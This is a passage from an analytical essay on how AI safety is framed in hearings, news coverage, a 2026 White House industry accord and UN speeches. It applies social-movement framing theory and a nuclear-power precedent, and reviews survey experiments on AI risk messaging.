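People can lose standing in a debate even when no one formally excludes them. Leach takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine for harvesting tomatoes, and the industry later lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a technology that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress, so the harm to the workers was never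 properly considered.

### What one reader of the transcripts can establish

Leach worked alone, sorting passages of one to six lines into themes. Her method can show that witnesses and senators gave these accounts and how they argued, but not how common the accounts were, because she did not count the passages. Another reader might have sorted them differently, particularly since Leach set out to find industry-dominated ideas of the public interest.

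A bigger problem is that Leach quotes only five of the 21 witnesses, four of them from industry. None of the five testified at the last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", whose witnesses included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher. Readers of the study can't tell whether anyone challenged the three accounts.

The evidence that senators took their ideas from industry is also thin. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, but Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about AI built on Chinese Communist values at the first hearing, four hearings before Gupta's warning about China. The senators could have heard such ideas from companies elsewhere, or from others in Washington. Leach has good evidence that the two groups talked alike, but much less evidence that either persuaded the other.

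### Who spoke in the news

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Its dataset contained 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular, free English-language sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India.

The researchers used frame semantics, in which a frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles people and things play in it. This differs from Entman's meaning of "frame". For example, in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes a situation with a speaker (the artists) and a topic (using the images). A program trained on FrameNet, a database of such situations, labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and found about 420,000 frames in them. The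 researchers then compared how often each frame occurred before and after the launch.

| Semantic frame | Typical trigger | Share of all frames before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "reported" | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Leadership | "CEO" | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Warning | "warn" | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Businesses | (names a type of organisation) | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage came to centre on experts and political leaders. Their counts support only the weaker claim that reporters used more quotations and mentioned more people with titles. The researchers did not check who the speakers were, and a speaker can be a newspaper ("The New York Times reported") or a chatbot. The Leadership frame also groups company bosses with politicians, so the rise could come mainly from phrases like "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman".

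They suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, made the industry's dominance of the debate worse. The smaller share of frames about businesses doesn't fit this very well, though a reporter can quote an executive without using a word for "company". The industry almost certainly got more attention in absolute terms, because the average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842.

An earlier study, Brennen and others (2019), did count names. According to Ryazanov and colleagues' summary, it found that ten scholars received 70 percent of the media space given to AI experts in the United States and Britain, that women made up 6 percent of the experts, and that reporters favoured experts from industry over those at universities. Both studies are now old, and the newer one ends in May 2023, so it doesn't show whom reporters quoted about the Hugging Face breach three years later.

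### Who was in the room in 2026

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord came out of a private lunch, which House Speaker Mike Johnson and cabinet officials also attended, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The six signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

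Each signatory company promised four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor the models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

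None of the four requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that its terms might one day become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

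According to The Free Press Journal, when Trump was asked why the rules were not tougher, he answered that the AI chiefs "love" America. His answer is a nearly pure example of the elite frame because it gives the character of a few people as the reason not to check them more closely.

Six days earlier, Altman and Amodei had addressed the Security Council, along with Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions. Amodei's proposals to states included a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and a system for reporting incidents,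 according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

Outside evaluators may soon have the access that had set Anthropic's own staff apart, since Amodei has promised it to them. How much that access helps anyone else depends on what the evaluators are free to publish and whether the company can dismiss them for publishing it.

In November, governments issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which opens with a commitment to safe and widely available AI. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and credits policymakers, researchers and AI companies with the groundwork for cooperation.

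These texts and speeches give the public quite different parts.

| Text or speech | The public's part |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Customers and citizens whose trust the companies should earn |
| Altman at the UN | The people to whom governments answer |
| Amodei at the UN | People whom agreements between states would protect |
| Bengio at the UN | Citizens who can reject the companies' account of the race |
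| Paris Declaration | Citizens to protect, along with businesses and institutions |

Altman gave the public the most formal power, but some governments on the Security Council do not answer to voters in any ordinary sense. The American government does, but it had just turned him down. The day before he spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. OpenAI's president then signed an accord that leaves the controls to the companies. Altman may still have been sincere, since he and Amodei had both pushed for government guardrails and the accord may have been the most they could get from Trump.

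Bengio told the council that citizens and their governments should not believe companies that claim to be trapped in a race, which "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman conceded part of this, saying that companies were not necessarily locked into a race and had slowed down on their own before, according to Zee News. This differs sharply from the inevitability that Leach heard in Altman's 2023 testimony.

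### Do warnings give executives authority?

Many critics think that an executive who warns of catastrophe gains power by it. O’Sullivan gives the fullest version of this charge. By warning that AI could end humanity, he argues, the people building it come to look like "humanity's reluctant guardians". Guardians need a lot of money, few restrictions and the freedom to decide quickly. Once extinction is at stake, public debate looks like a luxury, and companies can tell anyone who objects that the technology is too complicated for them. (He also thinks the warnings distract from present harms, which is a separate claim about what audiences pay attention to.)

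An editorial in the journal Nature, republished in part by the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint. According to the editorial, talk of doomsday encourages investment in technology firms, weakens the case for regulating them, and lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told Nature that open letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

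Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) suggest that one way people come to be treated as entitled to speak about AI safety is by making numerical predictions. They think such figures look objective and turn whoever produces them into an expert on the future. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, with at least two of the three researchers reading each one, and found many predictions of this kind. One paper estimated a 5 percent chance of human-level AI within a few years. Another argued that a certain type of system could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

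If Bareis and colleagues are right, the estimates of total risk that Collman and colleagues want from AI companies could impress readers more than they should. But Bareis and colleagues didn't test how readers respond to the numbers, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

The reviewers also argue that companies that build AI while warning that it may escape control are certain to get attention. The 81 papers are poor evidence for this, since they are academic articles and, by the reviewers' own account, only one explicitly examined the interests of big technology companies. The reviewers credit JD Vance's ties to two investors, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is plainly doubtful, since Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

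O'Sullivan's best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that money took priority over the mission as soon as the two conflicted. That is a fair reading of Microsoft's part, but the board had acted because it doubted Altman's candour, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how seriously anyone took the risk of extinction.

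O'Sullivan's claim that the warnings help companies avoid regulation is much weaker, because some of his own examples count against it. He complains that Biden's Executive Order 14110 put its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models, and that the EU's AI Act has a section on risks from such models. Both applied to the companies whose leaders had issued the warnings. Bareis and colleagues add a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have imposed compulsory safety tests and legal liability on large developers, but the governor vetoed it. If executives were using fear of catastrophe to avoid rules, they had not been very successful. O'Sullivan could still reply that such rules leave the definition of danger to the same experts.

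### Who else gives warnings

Many of the people who warn about AI don't run AI companies. Bengio and Russell spent most of their careers at universities, and both signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have cost the leading companies money. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Even Bareis and colleagues grant that the proponents include "notable and well-acclaimed scientists".

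Saying that scientists have "no stake" is a bit too strong, since they can gain attention, grants and seats on official panels by warning of danger. O'Sullivan describes how donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, paid for research on AI safety and encouraged people to take government jobs. But the critics also compete for funding and attention, and the executives who play down the danger have as much money at stake as those who stress it. Disqualifying speakers with a financial interest would exclude Nvidia, which is optimistic, as well as Anthropic, which warns of danger.

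The companies also did not invent the idea. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good in the 1950s and 1960s, half a century before OpenAI existed, though companies may well have made use of the fear since then.

### What a motive can settle

As with the warnings about China, a warning isn't false just because the speaker profits from it. The motive matters when listeners have no other evidence, which is often the case with unreleased models because only the company has tested them. It's then reasonable to discount an interested party's claims until someone else can check them.

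The Hugging Face breach allowed a partial check on executives' warnings about AI. "We were attacked by AI", Delangue told the Security Council, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Delangue has interests of his own, and he used the speech to argue for open-source AI, but OpenAI confirmed the attack despite having every reason to deny it. Executives therefore did not make up the danger of agents breaking into other companies' systems to seem important. The breach is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require AI systems to do far more than break into a company's systems.

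Even a true warning doesn't prove that the people giving it should be in charge. If AI is as dangerous as Altman and Amodei told the council, the companies that profit from it have a serious conflict of interest, which is a reason to give outsiders more power over them. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and, in the same speech, told governments not to defer to the companies. O’Sullivan comes close to this position when he writes that the distribution of power over technology is a political choice whether or not superintelligence arrives. He also proposes that developers should have to show their systems are safe before releasing them, which would suit many people who fear extinction.

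The better argument for a small circle is speed. Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away, and a citizens' assembly could take that long to choose members and hear witnesses. But the public doesn't have to judge each model as it comes out. A legislature could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and who must be able to stop a release, then leave the testing to people with the necessary skills. The White House Accord instead leaves each company to decide when its controls are good enough.

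## What does framing theory predict about who will object?

Framing theory predicts that people are likely to object when a description of a problem gives them someone to blame, a remedy to ask for and a reason to think asking will help. Theories from political science predict how many people will join in. Researchers developed these theories by studying disarmament campaigns, takeover rules and nuclear power stations, so applying them to AI safety takes some guesswork.

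### What moves people to act together

Entman's four functions can describe any message. Sociologists who study protest ask a narrower question: what persuades people to act together? They call the beliefs that inspire and justify a movement's campaigns its "collective action frames". In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford argued that such a frame has three tasks, and Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, reviewed the research that followed:

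- diagnosis: what is wrong, and who or what is to blame
- prognosis: a remedy, or at least a plan of attack
- motivation: a reason to join in

Groups that agree on a problem can still fight over what to blame for it. American peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was the danger but disagreed bitterly about its main cause. The proposed causes included moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry and capitalism. In one study, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their problems but directed their anger at the Dutch government. The choice of cause also narrows the remedies that seem reasonable.

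Benford found that disarmament activists gave one another four kinds of reason to act: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was a duty. The more the activists stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they believed they could prevent it, and they kept going by appealing to duty. People who warn about extinction from AI may well have the same problem.

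By this standard the extinction statement of 2023 is a poor collective action frame, since it blames nobody and gives readers nothing to do.

The sociologist William Gamson, who listened to groups of ordinary people discussing politics for his book *Talking Politics* (1992), divided collective action frames differently, into three components. The first is injustice, moral indignation at harm that somebody has caused. Gamson thought this indignation needs a fairly concrete human target, because people who blame impersonal forces tend to put up with their situation. The second is agency, the belief that people like oneself can change things. The third is identity, a sense of "we", usually against a "they".

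Gamson claimed that every collective action frame contains an injustice component. Benford and Snow found little support for this, since religious and self-help movements often lack one, but they agreed that injustice frames are very common in movements for political or economic change. The industry witnesses who told senators that AI was inevitable were, in Gamson's terms, weakening agency, because there is little point in complaining to developers about something that seems impossible to stop.

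### Why some frames resonate

Snow and Benford also proposed six conditions to explain why some frames appeal to their audience and others fail. The first three in the table concern a frame's credibility, and the other three concern its salience, or how much it matters to the audience.

| Condition | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the group's claims fit together, and fit what it does? | Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, preached nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition |
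| Empirical credibility | Can the audience point to something as evidence? | Chinese students in 1989 cited Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union |
| Credibility of the speakers | Does the audience trust them? | Peace groups put former members of the defence establishment, such as Daniel Ellsberg, on the platform |
| Centrality | How important are these values in the audience's lives? | Conservative Protestants organised against pornography |
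| Experiential commensurability | Does the frame match everyday experience? | Many Czech women rejected feminism after a communist state had imposed paid work on top of their housework |
| Narrative fidelity | Does it fit the culture's own stories and beliefs? | The Chinese students drew on traditional accounts of self-sacrifice |

A claim has empirical credibility if some audience accepts the evidence for it, even if the claim is false. The members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft was following a comet, and they took the comet as sufficient evidence. But a movement whose evidence convinces only a few people will probably stay small.

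Benford and Snow state nearly all the conditions as hypotheses. By 2000 many studies supported narrative fidelity, but few had examined consistency, and nobody had directly tested how much centrality contributes.

A safety framework connects poorly with readers' everyday experience, since very few of them have dealt with a zero-day exploit. Executives who warn of catastrophe keep building the technology they warn about, and listeners who notice the inconsistency may distrust the warning, the company or both.

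### How a dispute grows

A frame can resonate with the people who hear it and still reach hardly anyone. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) distinguished how strongly people feel about a conflict from its scope, or how many people take part. He later compared politics to a street fight in which the watching crowd often decides the result, because it is much larger than the group fighting and never quite neutral. The reading notes *Schattschneider the semisovereign people* quote his conclusion that "the outcome of all conflict is determined by the scope of its contagion". The losing side therefore has a reason to call in bystanders, while the winning side would rather keep the conflict private.

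One conflict can also push another aside. In *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960), Schattschneider argued that when politicians get people to divide along a new line, former opponents may end up on the same side, and the older quarrel fades. A company and its domestic critics, for example, are on the same side of a line between America and China.

Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for a book that became a standard work on American policy, wanted to explain why some policies stay the same for decades and then change quickly. Two ideas from that book do most of the work: the policy image, which is the way people understand an issue, and the venue, which is a body with authority to decide it. The process runs roughly like this:

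1. A small group of officials and companies manages an issue under a favourable image, often a technical one, and outsiders leave it alone.
2. Opponents spread a less favourable image, such as danger or waste.
3. The new image gives another venue, perhaps a court or a state government, a reason to claim the issue.
4. That venue listens to different people, which spreads the new image and attracts further venues.

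Since the last two steps reinforce each other, change can be fast once it starts.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why step 1 can last so long. He compared takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that company managers generally got their way while voters paid no attention. Takeover law is dull and complicated, so politicians gain few votes by mastering it. They leave it to people who already understand it, often in informal committees that include managers, and journalists rely on the same managers to explain it. Once voters care about a subject, as they do about executive pay, politicians can gain by opposing the managers, whose expertise then gives them less influence.

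Securitization theory, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998), explains how an issue comes to be treated as an emergency. A speaker claims that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival and that ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it, then asks for exceptional measures. If the audience that matters agrees, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. Without that agreement, the speaker has made only an attempt, which the book calls a "securitizing move". People in official positions succeed more easily.

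In Culpepper's theory, public attention usually weakens experts and managers, but in securitization theory, fewer people get to decide even if everyone is watching.

### Nuclear power, the closest precedent

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied a technology that experts had promoted as safe and much of the public came to fear. They followed its coverage in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the late 1980s. According to Scribd's *Media Influence on Nuclear Opinion*, the study treats media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems in which people construct the meaning of an issue.

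For the first two decades of the nuclear age, the frame that Gamson and Modigliani call "progress" had almost no competition. It presented electricity as the good use of the atom and the bomb as the bad one. The essay *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes the "peaceful atom" as almost a sedative, which calmed fears of the bomb by promising a technical answer to energy shortages. In October 1966 part of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit, and the national media hardly covered it. Gamson and Modigliani argue that this was because journalists had no other frame ready.

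Several frames for nuclear power were available by the late 1970s. After the oil embargo of 1973, supporters argued that nuclear power would free America from dependence on foreign oil. Opponents argued that it cost too much, that gentler sources of energy were better, or that a profit-seeking industry was escaping public control. Gamson and Modigliani called this last frame "public accountability". In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, public accountability and "runaway technology" became the main ways of interpreting the accident, and Time put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened both frames.

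The two American accidents involved similar kinds of failure but drew very different reactions. The comparison is imperfect because Three Mile Island caused many people to flee their homes, which would have been news under any frame.

Public opinion changed less neatly than media coverage. Support for nuclear power had started to fall before Three Mile Island, and it partly recovered after a burst of bad publicity. More people supported nuclear power in general than would accept a plant in their own community. The relation between age and support also changed over the decades. Gamson and Modigliani thought media coverage helped make sense of these results, but they did not claim it caused them. Journalists and the public were also reacting to the same events and rising costs.

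Baumgartner and Jones also used nuclear power as a leading example, but their account puts more weight on institutions. In the 1950s one federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and one joint committee of Congress supervised it. Critics who failed to persuade either took their case to courts, state governments and other committees. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977, both before Three Mile Island.

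The case contains rough equivalents of the three AI frames. "Progress" resembles the technical frame, energy independence the geopolitical one, and public accountability the critical version of the elite frame. The runaway frame also has an equivalent in the talk of genies at the Senate hearings. Gamson and Modigliani found the runaway frame more resigned than hostile, as one would expect from Gamson's idea of agency.

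Cohen and Lichter complained in *Nuclear Power* that "nonexperts" had taken over decisions that professionals used to make, even though most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy. If they were right, opposition could spread without experts changing their minds as a group, and a few visible dissenters with good credentials were probably enough.

The change also wasn't permanent. Big Think dates a partial reversal to 2001, under George W. Bush, and a dissertation by Ainsworth (2026) traces how nuclear power went from a symbol of catastrophe to a necessary part of cutting carbon emissions. People now weigh the danger of nuclear power against that of climate change.

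### A prediction for each AI safety frame

This table lists predictions derived from these theorists' work, along with observations that would count against each one. The theorists themselves made no predictions about AI safety.

| Frame | Derived prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Objections come mostly from rival experts until harm becomes local or experts split in public | Sustained protest by non-specialists against a company's tests or thresholds before either happens, or no wider protest long after both have |
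| Race | Domestic critics go quiet because others can associate them with the adversary, while diplomats, peace groups and excluded states object | Domestic critics who are just as numerous and blunt when officials invoke China as when they don't, or excluded states that object no more to a race than to the same policy under another description |
| Elite | Objections come from both political parties, because the frame names a culprit | Objections that come mainly from one party, or that ignore the people named |

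Together, several of the theories predict little public objection to technical framing. A capability threshold has no villain and no identifiable victim, so it doesn't provoke the indignation Gamson describes. It also fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because the subject is too dull to attract much public attention and the main venue is the company's own safety committee. Harm in a particular town would change this, because people could then compare the company's claims with their own experience.

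The phrase "experts split in public" can be read in two ways. AI researchers have disagreed publicly about extinction risk since 2023 at the latest. If that counts as a split, the technical frame should already have stopped protecting anyone, and protest should already have widened. On a stricter reading, experts who have examined the same model must disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough. That can hardly happen while only the company has full access. The outside evaluators whom Amodei promised to admit could therefore widen the dispute if they can publish their findings. More transparency would then bring more objections, at least at first, even if the models were no more dangerous than before.

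Local protests also need to be sorted by motive. When residents oppose a data center because of its noise or electricity use, their protest is weak evidence of how people react to safety tests.

The race prediction relies on displacement and securitization. Once the main conflict is between America and China, a domestic critic of an American company can look like someone helping China. If officials have also persuaded the public that national survival is at stake, delay looks disloyal as well as harmful.

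Silence is hard to observe, however, and critics can reword their objections instead of dropping them. The Chinese students of 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they asked for reform and stressed their devotion to the community. American critics can similarly argue that safety tests will help the country win the AI race, which is close to what Anthropic told the White House in 2025. A race frame might then change what critics say without reducing their number. A researcher would have to compare critics' language as well as count them, ideally by following the same people before and after officials began to invoke China.

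The failure of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Supporters of the ban cited the Chinese threat, but it did not become law. One failure doesn't refute the prediction, since the ban might have won even less support without that argument.

The second half of the race prediction is too easy to satisfy. China would oppose American chip controls however they were described, because the controls hurt it. Objections from peace groups and from diplomats whose countries lose nothing from the controls would be a better test, because those objections are more likely to be provoked by the language of a race.

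The prediction about the elite frame comes mostly from Gamson. A handful of named executives is an unusually concrete target. Blaming the same people can also connect grievances that otherwise have little in common. Benford and Snow describe West German activists who campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s and won over peace, ecology, women's and labour groups by linking the campaign to each group's concerns. The heads of AI companies could likewise become a shared target for people worried about jobs, children or extinction. Even the admiring version of the elite frame can have this effect, because naming the eminent people in charge also identifies whom to blame.

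Objectors who agree on who is to blame may disagree about the remedy. One may want a strong regulator, and another may distrust regulators as much as companies. The prediction covers only who will object, so a coalition that split over legislation would not contradict it.

Party loyalty makes cross-party objection less likely. After Trump praised the executives who signed his accord, his supporters had a reason to defend them, and his opponents had an extra reason to attack them. If people in both parties still objected after that, it would be much better evidence for the prediction than cross-party objection from before the parties took sides.

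All three predictions are easiest to test on texts or speeches in which one frame clearly dominates. The Center for AI Safety's press release would be nearly useless as a test because it combines all three frames, so almost any pattern of objections would fit one of the predictions.

### Is resonance just another word for success?

Researchers often judge whether a frame resonated by whether the movement succeeded, so it is circular for them to then explain the success by the resonance. Benford and Snow admit that studies of contests between movements and their opponents tend to state or imply "the tautology that those who won employed the most resonant framings". The six conditions can make this worse, because someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a condition that fits it.

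Benford (1997), in a critique of his own field, thought it was time for systematic empirical studies of framing. Researchers had mostly studied movements that had some success, which makes it difficult to tell what a successful frame has that an unsuccessful one lacks. The work on Czech feminism is valuable partly because it examines a frame that failed.

The framing theorists' best reply is that researchers can assess the conditions before the result is known, or measure resonance separately from success. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, partly did this with surveys of more than 5,000 protesters at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. One of the two qualities she examined was whether a frame matched people's everyday experience. Researchers can use surveys like these to compare protests, but not to find out why other people stayed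 at home, because everyone who answered had already turned up.

The same rule should apply to AI. Anyone testing the elite prediction has to decide which texts use the elite frame before looking at who objected to them. Otherwise any document that angers both parties will start to look elitist.

### Money, organisation and political openings

A second group of sociologists thinks framing theorists are wrong about what causes people to mobilise. In this view, people always have grievances, and whether they act on them depends on their money, staff and organisation. Others stress political openings, such as a sympathetic court or a split in the government. On either account, the frames activists use may have little effect on whether people mobilise.

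Benford and Snow cite a study of the American civil rights movement by the sociologist Steve Valocchi. It found that the "rights" frame won the movement's internal disputes because of who controlled the funding, who had the favour of political elites and whom those elites repressed, rather than because it resonated best.

Nuclear power is another example. American orders for new reactors had collapsed by 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) compares the United States with France. France had activists too, but its institutions were closed to them, and it went on building reactors. The comparison is strong evidence that openings affect whether objectors win. The three predictions concern whether people object in the first place, and the comparison is weaker evidence about that,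 because French opponents of nuclear power did protest.

Framing theorists reply that people have to notice an opening before they can use it. Gamson and David Meyer argued in 1996 that activists constantly interpret political opportunities, and that a movement which exaggerates its chances may improve them by acting. EBSCO's *Framing Theory* includes this relationship between interpretation and opportunity among the basics of the subject. Benford and Snow add that opportunities are not purely a matter of interpretation.

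Some evidence also suggests that frames matter alongside the other factors. Daniel Cress and Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to gains for the homeless. A clear diagnosis or remedy was present in more of these combinations than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three. But 15 organisations are very few to divide among six combinations, and Snow was testing a theory he had helped to found. Benford and Snow acknowledge that a single study can't settle the matter.

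Edward Walsh and colleagues concluded in 1993 that the way opponents of proposed waste incinerators first framed their protest may have mattered more than the community's wealth, its level of organisation or the size of the plant. Protesters who argued for recycling could appeal to a wider public than those who just didn't want an incinerator nearby. Even so, more than 25 years after the field began, *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (2014) was still discussing where research was needed.

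For AI, a fair test would compare responses to the same frame in places with different political openings. American companies make much the same arguments to Congress and to state legislatures, which differ in how easily outsiders can get a hearing. If people object to the same argument only where legislators are receptive, political openings explain more than the frame does. If similar people object in both places but succeed in only one, the frame may explain why they object, while their success may depend on the political opening.

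Older beliefs also complicate these predictions. Some sociologists complain that researchers use "frame" when they mean ideology, a broad and lasting set of beliefs about politics and life. Snow and Benford (2000) answered that they had never recommended substituting one term for the other, and had included ideology in their work from the start. In their account, activists build frames partly out of ideologies that people already hold. Someone who has distrusted big companies for thirty years will probably object to AI companies however they are described, so it would be a mistake to count that objection as evidence for the elite frame. Experiments can address this by randomly assigning the description each person reads.

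## Do these frames change opinions in experiments?

Reading a few hundred words about AI can change people's opinions of it, at least for the duration of a survey. It usually has much less effect on what they want governments to do. Most experiments have compared articles on AI's benefits with articles on its dangers, so they provide only indirect evidence about the technical, race and elite frames.

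### How a framing experiment works

Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, apart from small chance differences. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three such experiments on bias in AI systems, which the institute ran with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. People in the experimental groups had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before they answered questions, while the control group went straight to the questions. With this common design, a difference between the groups may come from the frame or just from half a minute spent thinking about AI. Comparing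 groups that read different messages avoids this problem.

Surveys without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the March event to see whether its views of the risk shifted. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of any shift came from the talk and how much came from people guessing the survey's purpose.

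In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw a warning about using language models for health information and 116 did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the models was 2.73 with a warning and 3.13 without, a gap of 0.40. Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, is this gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The standard deviation was about 0.9, and Cohen's d was −0.45.

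By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.45 means that about two-thirds of the people who saw a warning trusted the models less than the average person who saw none, compared with half if the warning had no effect.

Other researchers report the shift in points on the answer scale. A half-point shift is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5 but almost nothing on one from −100 to 100.

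### Articles about an arms race

The best-known test of the race frame is from June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. They reported it the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article, each with a different message and speaker:

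- a National Security Council official, for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk, on the risk that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking, on the same risk, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people

All respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

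Only the Musk article clearly changed readers' opinions. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though agreement was weak to begin with. The official's article did not noticeably raise support for investment, but the control group had also just read about an arms race. The experiment therefore shows that one more article added little for people who had already read about a race, and it can't show how the race frame affects people who haven't just read about one.

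More recently, America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33 percent. The poll had no control group, so the rise may partly reflect respondents guessing the pollster's aim. The result also depends on which consideration the question raises. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* presented safety as the competing consideration, most voters preferred stricter rules.

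### Beliefs move further than policy views

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used two mock news articles of a little over 400 words each. One, titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described how AI would improve health care, jobs, policing and schools. The other described the dangers of AI in the same areas. The experiment surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, including a control group that read only a definition of AI.

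The article on dangers lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. It also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points and trust in science by 0.22, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

These effects are fairly large, but the design may have inflated them. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the other two groups were therefore probably more attentive than the control group.

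Shorter texts have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier survey experiment, people read a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 59 percent among those told that it could solve many of the world's problems, 55 percent among those told that it could spell the end of humanity, and 58 percent among those told neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

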